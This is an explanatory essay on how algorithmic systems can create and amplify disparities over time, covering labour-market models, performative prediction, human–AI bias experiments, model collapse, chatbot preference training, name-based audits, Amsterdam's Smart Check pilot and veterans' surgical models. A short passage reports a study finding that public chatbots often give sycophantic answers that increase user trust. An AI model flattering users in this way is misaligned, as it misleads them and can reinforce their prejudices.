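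This problem is harder to fix than the lender's mistaken estimate. A model trained on complete and accurate records of these workers would correctly learn that members of B are less likely to be qualified. An employer who promoted some B workers as an experiment would find the same thing. A single employer couldn't close the gap by treating B better either, because workers don't know which employer they will meet and so wouldn't change their plans.

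Coate and Loury then asked what happens if the law requires equal promotion rates. Employers promote 84 per cent of A. If B makes up 10 per cent of the workforce, it is cheaper for employers to match that rate in B than to turn away good A workers. But promoting every B worker who passes or gets an unclear result brings the rate to only 52 per cent, so employers also have to promote two-thirds of those who fail. An untrained B worker now has a 73 per cent chance of promotion, so training is worth less than $2,700, and the share of B workers who train drops to 27 per cent. After a few more rounds it settles at 20 per cent, half the share before the law.

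The same law can also end the stereotype permanently. If employers come to expect 80 per cent of B to train and apply the same standard to both groups, 80 per cent will train, promotion rates will be equal, and repealing the law will have no effect. Coate and Loury show that this is the only possible result under certain conditions, such as when the test reveals little about who has trained.

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested the theory in laboratory experiments. They easily reproduced most features of the good outcome, but participants' behaviour diverged from the predicted bad outcome. This is a reason to doubt that affirmative action usually backfires, though a laboratory can't reproduce years of schooling and job-hunting.

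A subsidy avoids the trap. If the government paid half of B's training costs, 80 per cent of B would train even under the strict standard, and employers who updated their expectations would then relax it. According to a Microsoft Research article about a 2020 extension of the model to machine learning, subsidising the cost of becoming qualified similarly raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in the long run. Using a separate model for each group was riskier because, where no model could judge people without error, it could lock in a group's low starting qualification rate, which a shared model would have raised.

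### Scores that may cause re-arrest

The workers in Coate and Loury's model react before anyone makes a decision about them. A risk score can affect a defendant later and more directly, by changing how the court treats them. Cowgill (2018), in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*, compared defendants whose scores were just above or just below a cut-off between risk categories. These defendants are almost alike, so any difference in their later records is most likely due to the category and the treatment that came with it. The comparison suggests that the prediction itself affected re-arrest. It applies only to people near a cut-off, and it does not show that anyone later retrained the score on the arrests it had helped to cause.

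*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) describes how a risk score could bring about the reoffending it predicts. In the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin judge cited his COMPAS score among the reasons for refusing probation. Many studies have found that people who go to prison reoffend more than similar people who don't, perhaps because they lose jobs, housing and family ties.

Suppose men and women are equally likely to reoffend: 30 per cent of either group would do so if not jailed, and 40 per cent if jailed. Judges wrongly believe that men are more dangerous, and jail 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. Then 36 per cent of the men and 32 per cent of the women reoffend. A developer who later trains a model on these records will find that being male predicts reoffending, and a standard accuracy test will confirm it. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that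 developers should therefore separate the risk that exists regardless of the prediction from the risk that the prediction creates. To do this, the developer has to estimate what would have happened to the same defendants under a different decision, because checking predictions against outcomes can't separate the two.

Introducing a risk score doesn't always increase detention. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared people booked just before and just after a large Texas county adopted one. It found less detention before trial and signs of a small rise in non-violent reoffending over the same period. The simplest explanation is that people who are free have more opportunity to offend. This effect is the reverse of the prison effect and appears sooner, so a study that followed defendants only until their trial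 would miss most of the harm that Khosrowi and van Basshuysen describe.

### When repeated updating settles down

A prediction that changes what it predicts is called performative. Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They describe a provider who releases a model, lets people respond, retrains on the new data and repeats. The process reaches a stable point when the model is already the best fit to the data it brings about, so retraining no longer changes it.

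Updating is certain to converge to a single stable point if people react weakly enough:

ε × β / γ < 1.

Here ε is how much the population changes when the model changes by one unit, β is how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes, and γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The left-hand side acts like the factor a in the growth-or-decay arithmetic, so if it is 0.5, each update at least halves the distance to the stable point.

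Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the guarantee's assumptions fails, updating can fail to settle. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which the model alternates between the same two settings for ever. An auditor who saw a disparity rise and fall with alternate updates might attribute it to chance. Training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this method converges for a broader class of problems.

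Convergence does not show that a system is fair, however. The voice assistant with 1,000 non-native users and a 40 per cent error rate is at a stable point, and so are the employers who expect little of group B. Hashimoto and colleagues note that a provider can stabilise ordinary training by adding curvature to the loss, which raises γ, but the system may then settle at an unfair point. A disparity may have stopped changing only because the people who were going to leave have left.

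Sometimes every stable point is unfair to someone. Microsoft Research gives the example of a university that admits students by their score on the SAT, an American entrance exam. Qualified students in one group score above 1200, and in the other above 1500. If the cutoff is 1400, students in the first group have less reason to work towards qualifying, so fewer applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500 are qualified the next year. The university then raises the cutoff to 1500, which discourages the first group further. When groups differ like this, a single rule tends to end up favouring one of them, and which one can depend on where the rule started.

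*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops ways to calculate margins of error for a model that is still being retrained. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) combines repeated updating with training for the worst case and analyses when the combination converges. A bank or employer can't tell from either result whether its own updates will settle, because that depends on ε, which depends on how real people respond to the model. To estimate ε, a bank could use slightly different cut-offs in randomly chosen branches and record who applies, who repays and who gives up in each. It would have to wait for the answer, because a borrower may take a year or two to default, and several years may pass before a discouraged student is missing from the applicants.

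## People and generative models that learn from each other

Employers' low expectations can change how workers behave, and a model's recommendations can also change the people who make decisions. Recruiters who work with a biased model may come to share its bias, and if the next model learns from their judgements, the bias may grow. Generative models, which produce text or images, could spread this feedback loop far beyond the workplace, because they learn from huge collections of human writing and pictures, and people then read and look at what they produce.

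### A slight bias in judging faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants that tested the idea. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these 5,000 answers then classified 65 per cent of 300 new sets as more sad, increasing the bias from 3 percentage points to 15.

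To find out why, they trained the same model on other labels.

| Labels used in training | Bias in the labels | Bias in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers, 3% switched to "more sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers, 63% of them correct | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% of them "more sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

The bias grew when the labels were noisy. If the labels are random and unrelated to the faces, the model is most accurate when it always answers "more sad", which matches 53 per cent of them. Sorting plumbers by clicks turned a slight preference into a large gap in much the same way. Interview scores and performance ratings are noisy too, so a model that learns from them could exaggerate a small bias against one group. A provider can check for this before launch by comparing the disparity in the labels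 with that in the model's output.

Next, another 50 people judged faces with the model's help. They gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs, which they did in 33 per cent of the cases where the model disagreed. More importantly, the share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's answer for that set, rose from 49.9 per cent when they worked alone to an average of 56.3 per cent with the model. Psychologists regard a rise of this size, 0.84 standard deviations, as large. With the model, the share climbed from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last.

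When the partners were instead people who had trained on the first group's answers, they showed about the same bias as that group, and participants who worked with them did not become significantly more biased. The researchers also ran two versions in which they misled participants about who was answering.

| Where the answers came from | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
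|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI | 51% | 61% |
| Model | A person | 51% | 55% |
| People | AI | 49% | 55% |
| People | A person | no significant change | no significant change |

The model's influence therefore came partly from its stronger bias and partly from the label "AI". The label had the most effect on whether participants changed their minds. They did so in 32 per cent of disagreements with people they believed were an AI, compared with 11 per cent when they knew they were dealing with people.

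This is good evidence for one round of the loop, from people to a model and back to other people, but weaker evidence for the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe. By the end, participants had moved most of the way towards the model's 65 per cent but had not passed it. For the bias to keep growing, a second model would have to learn from their answers and exaggerate the bias again. The results with noisy labels make that plausible, but the experiment stopped before that step. Much of the original bias came from people's first few minutes on the task. They answered "more sad" 57 per cent of the time in the first block and 52 per cent after that, so leaving out those early answers would have given the model less bias to exaggerate.

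### Accurate systems and pictures of managers

The same influence can improve people's judgement. In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going to the right, and worked in turn with three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too high, and one made random errors. After people worked with the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After they worked with the biased one, their estimates rose slightly, from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high on average.

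Both effects were larger in follow-up tests where 50 people worked with only one algorithm for five blocks. Estimates ended up 5 points too high on average with the biased algorithm, and the bias grew by about a point per block. With the accurate one, the average error fell by 3.6 points.

Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a recruiter's claim to ignore the software's bad advice.

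The third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced images of white men 85 per cent of the time. Participants chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, that share went from 28 to 27 per cent.

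Participants saw each group of pictures for only 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at an image while scrolling on a phone. But the researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards and say nobody yet knows how long it lasts. Guessing who looks like a manager is also very different from deciding whom to hire.

People pick up habits from chatbots outside the laboratory. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. After the launch, speakers more often used words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous". This change in vocabulary is fairly harmless, and the analysis did not test whether people also pick up a chatbot's assumptions about women or ethnic minorities.

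### Recruiters who see biased recommendations

Many employers and regulators rely on a person to catch biased recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do so with 528 participants in the United States, most of whom had at least some experience of hiring or managing staff. Each participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for a job. Two white candidates and two from another group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) were equally well qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves. In the moderate condition, they copied the rate at which real language models had preferred white candidates, and in the severe condition, they recommended candidates from only one group.

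The researchers counted how often participants chose more white than non-white candidates. Because each participant had to pick three of the four good candidates, this count also gives each group's selection rate. These are the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | Participants who chose more white candidates | White candidates chosen | Non-white candidates chosen |
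|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced | 49% | 74% | 76% |
| Moderately pro-white | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Severely pro-white | 90% | 95% | 55% |
| Severely pro-non-white | 9% | 55% | 95% |

Even the moderate bias lowered the selection-rate ratio to 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold. Under moderate bias, participants preferred white candidates at almost exactly the recommended rate. They resisted the severe bias only a little. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45 per cent less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the recommendations strongly favoured the other group.

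Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure whether people link a racial group with high or low status. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13 per cent. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and people's test scores did not help predict their choices. This result alone does not justify employers buying bias training.

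The design made it easy to follow the advice. With four equally good candidates and three places, participants had to leave someone out, and the recommendation broke the tie with no apparent downside. Recruiters have a reason to object when they think the recommended candidate is worse, but the experiment did not test whether they do. In real hiring, though, many applicants are also commonly hard to tell apart, and small biases can then decide the outcome without anyone making an obvious mistake.

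### What recruiters did on a Danish job portal

Field evidence is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, a model has recommended 100 candidates at the start of each search, and recruiters can use or skip that list. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025 and compares the share of available women selected with the share of available men selected.

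| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The model alone (top of its list) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all choices | 0.85 |
| – choices from the list | 0.79 |
| – choices from their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters corrected part of the model's skew when they chose whom to contact from its list. On the vacancies where they used the model, the ratio was 0.66 for all 100 recommended candidates and 0.79 for those they contacted.

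It is less clear that using the list made recruiters fairer. They chose whether to open the list for each vacancy, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the job. The model's top choices were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters opened the list, so the type of job may explain some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

The ratio compares women and men across the whole database without accounting for who was suited to each job, so it does not measure discrimination directly either. Comparing candidates within the same line of work partly addresses this. Women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories.

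Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be deliberately seeking variety. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results, so recruiters would have to rely on other clues in the CV. More simply, looking closely at candidates may reduce the influence of whatever skewed the list. The ratio did improve at each stage, from the CVs recruiters saw, to those they opened, to the people they contacted.

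These recruiters also had advantages that the participants in the American experiment lacked. They recruited for a living, viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and could run their own searches. An employer who gives staff a shortlist and four minutes will probably get results closer to the American ones. A better model may even make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced ones stopped paying attention.

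Jobindex never retrained its model during the study, so the recruiters' corrections did not feed back into it. If the company retrained the model on the people the recruiters contacted, the new training data would be more balanced than the model's own recommendations. The recruiters' corrections would probably improve the next model's data, whereas a prejudiced loan officer's overrides can spoil it.

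How closely people follow a system can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old decisions. An audit in the first few months would have overstated the tool's lasting effect.

### Models that train on their own output

Generative models add a second route for feedback. People publish what these models produce, and developers collect training data from the internet, so a new model may learn from an older one's output. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online.

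Chance alone can then erase a rare group. Suppose 5 of the 100 portraits in a collection show people from group B. A model learns that B makes up 5 per cent and generates 100 new portraits. The next model trains only on those, and the cycle repeats. The new collection may include 3 people from B, or 7, and the next model learns that new share. If the number ever reaches zero, B never comes back, because later models have no examples of B to learn from. The chance that B has disappeared is under 1 per cent after one round, about 40 per cent after ten, and about 80 per cent after fifty.

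Real collections are much larger, and this kind of drift slows in proportion to their size. With a million portraits, losing a group that started at 5 per cent would typically take hundreds of thousands of rounds. Chance mainly threatens combinations with only a handful of examples, such as members of a small minority in an unusual job.

A model that slightly over-represents whatever is typical does more damage, because more data does not slow the effect. If each model divides the odds of producing someone from B by 1.1, B's share falls from 5 to 2 per cent after ten rounds and to less than 0.05 per cent after fifty.

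In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) used collections of face photographs to build chains of image generators, each of which learned from its predecessor's pictures, and chains of classifiers, each of which learned from its predecessor's labels. The generators gradually converged on the majority, and their mistakes accumulated. When both processes ran together on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell by 15 per cent and the minority group vanished.

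This was an early result and close to a worst case, because the chains had little independent data to correct them. Even when the researchers added real photographs to a classifier's training data, they chose them in proportions that matched the previous model's predictions. They did this to imitate people leaving a service that treats them badly. That is realistic for some products, but it removes the main limit on the feedback loop. Wyllie and colleagues note that earlier studies of linked generative models found that performance suffered when there was too little non-synthetic data.

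Suppose, in the portrait example, that 10 of every 100 training portraits are new photographs of real people, 5 per cent of whom belong to B. If chance is the only problem, B will still be missing from about one round in eight, but it will return. If each model also exaggerates the majority, B's share will settle at about 2.8 per cent instead of falling to zero. If half the portraits are new photographs, it will settle at about 4.6 per cent. A modest supply of human data therefore keeps a group from disappearing permanently, but the group can remain under-represented indefinitely.

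The fresh data also has to be independent of the model. If people have picked up its habits, as speakers have with ChatGPT's vocabulary, their new writing will bring some of those habits back into the training data. The data will also be skewed if members of B have stopped using the service.

Developers can instead select training batches so that combinations of traits, such as race and gender, are properly represented. Wyllie and colleagues did this in the same experiments, and it reduced the disparities. Developers need to know or estimate who belongs to which group, and they have to start while the rare group still appears in the data.

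### Ratings, flattery and stored memories

Chatbot developers also train their models on people's preferences. Users give an answer a thumbs up or down, or paid raters compare two answers. The developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers higher.

This can disadvantage a minority even if every rating is honest. In an invented example, 100 people compare two styles of answer, X and Y. Ninety belong to group A, and 54 of them prefer X. Ten belong to group B, and only one of them does. Overall, X wins by 55 to 45. A standard formula turns such votes into scores:

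chance that X wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)).

The difference in scores is therefore ln(55/45), or 0.20. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty, training changes the odds of answering in style X as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(0.20/β).

Suppose the chatbot originally used the two styles equally often. With β at 0.05, it will use style X in 98 per cent of its answers. Users in group A will then get the style they prefer in 60 per cent of answers, up from 50, while users in group B will get theirs in 12 per cent, down from 50. The average over all users rises from 50 to 55 per cent, so the developer sees an improvement. A stronger penalty or separate scores for different kinds of user would reduce the effect.

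*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and others in *Science*, which found that leading public chatbots often give sycophantic answers and that these answers increase users' trust and preference. A chatbot trained on users' approval could therefore learn to confirm a user's prejudice about another group. This is a conjecture, because the summary reports no comparison between groups.

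People can rate differently when they know what their ratings are for. In a study described in Communications of the ACM, participants played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants who thought their choices would train an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even though this cost them money, because they wanted to teach it fairness. They continued to do so later, when no AI was involved. Users can therefore deliberately push a system towards fairness, as others pushed Microsoft's Tay towards racism.

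Stored memories could produce a feedback loop without retraining. Some chatbots save facts about a user and refer to them in later conversations. Suppose a chatbot saves the fact that a woman has young children, then suggests part-time jobs when she asks for career advice. When she asks about one, it records an interest in part-time work and narrows its next suggestions further. A man with young children who asks the same questions might get different suggestions from the start. The model never changes, and a new account has no saved memories, so a test on one would miss the effect.

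The evidence from deployed products covers only parts of these loops. Leading chatbots flatter users, people pick up chatbots' words, and an image generator over-represented white men. None of this establishes that thumbs-up ratings or stored memories have made a commercial chatbot treat a protected group progressively worse. Both mechanisms are plausible, but testing them would require records of the same system before and after many rounds of feedback, which outsiders rarely have.

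### Changing only the user's name

It is simpler to test whether a chatbot treats users differently at a given moment. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, studied this in 2024 using users' names. ChatGPT can use a name when it answers, and names often suggest gender or ethnicity. An auditor can therefore submit the same request under two names and compare the answers. If enough pairs of answers differ in the same direction, the name is the likely cause.

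OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports tests of six language models on 66 tasks, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The tests found several subtle but systematic differences between groups. The study was an important early audit because it looked for unequal treatment in the kinds of conversation people actually have with the product, including stories and advice. Most fairness tests concern decisions about a third person, such as a job applicant, but this one examined the risk to the user.

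OpenAI acknowledges that the study mainly covered conversations in English and common American names, and that many users never give their name. Dialect, the topic of a question or a remark about religion can reveal just as much as a name. A chatbot could therefore respond to "Ashley" and "Brian" in the same way but still treat people differently after reading a few paragraphs of their writing.

OpenAI was still using a version of the test in 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a safety document for that family of models, describes more than 600 requests from users with typically male or female names. An older model, GPT-4o, rates the differences between answers for harmful stereotypes, and OpenAI says its ratings agreed with people's. The requests are deliberately difficult, because a random sample of ordinary ones would reveal little. If a harmful difference occurred in one ordinary request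 in 1,000, a random sample of 600 would have a 55 per cent chance of containing none.

OpenAI estimates bias in normal use by dividing the result by ten, because it considers the test requests about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones. This correction is rough and may become less accurate with each new model, because OpenAI chose requests that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini, an earlier model. A newer model may do well on those requests but stereotype people in other situations. Repeating the same requests helps the developer track a known problem across releases, but the developer also needs fresh samples from current conversations to find new problems.

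The GPT-5.6 test is also narrower than the 2024 study because it compares only male and female names, so it would not detect a growing disparity between, for example, Black and white users. Each test conversation begins with the user giving a name, which doesn't reproduce the effect of months of stored memories. To test that effect, an auditor could create pairs of accounts that differ only in the user's name, have the same series of conversations on both, and check whether the answers differ more over time.

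Companies that build products on these models are often better placed to run such tests, because they know what their customers use the chatbot for. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that these companies should test for fairness themselves and disclose information about their users and how they personalise answers. It also argues that model providers should disclose whom they serve, or at least enough for outside researchers to investigate, because nobody yet understands well how choices made in developing a model affect fairness in use.

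## Disparities measured over time in live systems

Most of the evidence on feedback comes from simulations and experiments whose rules the researchers wrote. Repeated measurements of the same disparity in real people's records are much rarer. Amsterdam's trial of a model for checking welfare applications produced some, and an auditor calculated others from five years of records at Barcelona's public job service. A third study tracked surgical risk models across ten years of records from US veterans' hospitals, although no doctor used those models on patients. Disparities changed in all three cases, so fairness drift has been observed, but feedback has not been proven to be the cause in any of them.

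### Amsterdam's welfare check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated.

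Smart Check scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that these cases looked very different from ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The training data had selective labels, because nobody had investigated the people whom caseworkers let through.

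As a rough calculation, suppose half of the training cases were investigation worthy, and 7 per cent of real applications are. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1, in the training data. Among real applicants the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of even, so the same evidence gives odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or 0.096, which is a chance of about 9 per cent. To flag only applications with at least a 56 per cent chance of being investigation worthy, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The calculation treats the caseworkers' 7 per cent as the true figure, which it may not be.

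### The false positive share

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. Officials chose it because an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too much on the model's efficiency. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

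| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrong flags ÷ all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ applicants who did not warrant investigation) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures non-Dutch applicants fared worse, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

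A less obvious weakness of the false positive share is that two groups can have the same share but different false positive rates. The share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that does not warrant investigation. The table implies that this proportion was 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for the others. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch level of 13.7 per cent, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their application would therefore have been more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

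### A correction that did not last

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

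The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data team reweighted its training data, giving some past cases more weight than others. In a hypothetical example, investigators found 40 cases worth investigating among 100 Western applicants and 60 among 100 non-Western applicants. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, each group has a weighted total of about 50. Swapping the two groups' weights for the remaining cases brings those to about 50 each as well. Training on the weighted data then no longer favors treating facts associated with nationality as signs of error.

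After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same, but the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, no better off. The city was satisfied, however, and stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

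In the spring and summer of 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Wrong flags were now 22 per cent more likely for women than for men, and more likely for Dutch nationals than for non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' findings on performance deserve more weight because the newsroom published the underlying counts, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

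"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the gap between men and women. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 15 per cent of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, the figure would be 3 or 4 per cent. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial, so chance is a less convincing explanation for that gap.

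### What changed between the test and the pilot

The reversal was a difference between the model's results in testing and in use. A feedback loop cannot explain it, because the pilot lasted only a few months and the city did not retrain the model on the pilot's results.

The gap between groups in the pilot could have had several ordinary causes. The threshold was probably too low, as Lighthouse Reports concludes from the large number of wrong flags, and moving a threshold can change the gap as well as the total. The reweighting may have overcorrected, because the team based it on past investigations and the 2023 applicants were a different population. The labels may also have contributed, since staff judged whether a flag was "wrong" and the city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had, as one would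 expect if staff were quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals after a closer look. No published analysis separates these explanations.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test the model for about 12 more months. A benefit recipients' advisory council had opposed the project since March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

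Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the city was returning to caseworkers who had biases of their own. The complaint about consistency is fair, but the city could not tell which process was worse in 2023, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and there was nothing to compare it with. For better evidence, the city would have needed caseworkers to keep screening some of the applications.

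### Ten years of surgical records

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 records, without race as an input, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then applied the models to each later quarter and compared the results for Black and white patients and for women and men.

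The researchers ran two versions of each model side by side. They left one as it was in 2013. In the other, they monitored calibration, which is the match between predicted and actual risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent have the complication. When calibration worsened across all patients together, a statistical procedure chose an adjustment to the predictions. Over the decade this happened twice for the death model, four times for the pneumonia model and six times for the readmission model. This method of maintaining medical models is common, and it does not take patient groups into account.

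| Gap between groups | Models left unchanged | Models updated for all patients together |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission accuracy, Black and white patients | Steady | Steady |
| Pneumonia accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Death accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
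| Pneumonia accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed about the same, and so ended up larger |

In the last row, the gap between men and women narrowed only because calibration got worse for men while holding steady for women, so a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. The updates corrected the predictions for men more than those for women, and the gap remained. Men accounted for 91 per cent of the operations, so an adjustment fitted to all patients together will mostly fit men.

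The accuracy gaps between women and men also need careful interpretation, because they began in women's favour. In the 2013 test, the models were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women. Only about 1 per cent of patients died, so the death model's accuracy depends almost entirely on how many survivors it correctly classed as low-risk. Women had fewer complications than men and so got fewer false alarms. Yet the share of actual cases that the readmission model caught was 14 points lower for women than for men, and the gap for the pneumonia model was 18 points. A hospital using such a model to decide who gets extra care after surgery would probably worry more about missed cases than false alarms, but if it compared only accuracy, it would conclude that the model worked worse for men.

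The racial disparity was more clearly a new problem. In the 2013 test, the pneumonia model was 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Its accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and a widening gap emerged that the updates did not close.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not adjust for multiple comparisons, but they set a stricter threshold than usual, reporting a trend only if chance would produce one like it less than 1 per cent of the time. Nine measures, three complications, two pairs of groups and two versions of each model gave 108 possible trends, so chance would account for about one. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though any single row of the table could be less reliable than it looks.

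### Drift without feedback, and a loop that hides success

The models in this study ran on historical records and did not affect any patient's treatment, so they could not have caused the changes. The study therefore cannot detect a feedback loop, but it is a valuable benchmark because it shows that gaps between groups can widen for years without feedback from the model.

The likely causes are changes in patients, treatment and record-keeping. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6 to 11.5 per cent, the readmission rate fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per cent, and the pandemic disrupted all three complication rates in 2020. The study does not show how much each contributed.

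A hospital can also change a model's measured performance by applying it to different patients. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines a model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses to identify patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. During the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have such thoughts or make an attempt. In February 2021 that number jumped to about 136, after the medical centre began applying the model to a much broader range of patients. Among patients like those in the original group, it was still about 22. Someone who saw only the overall number could have concluded that the model had stopped working.

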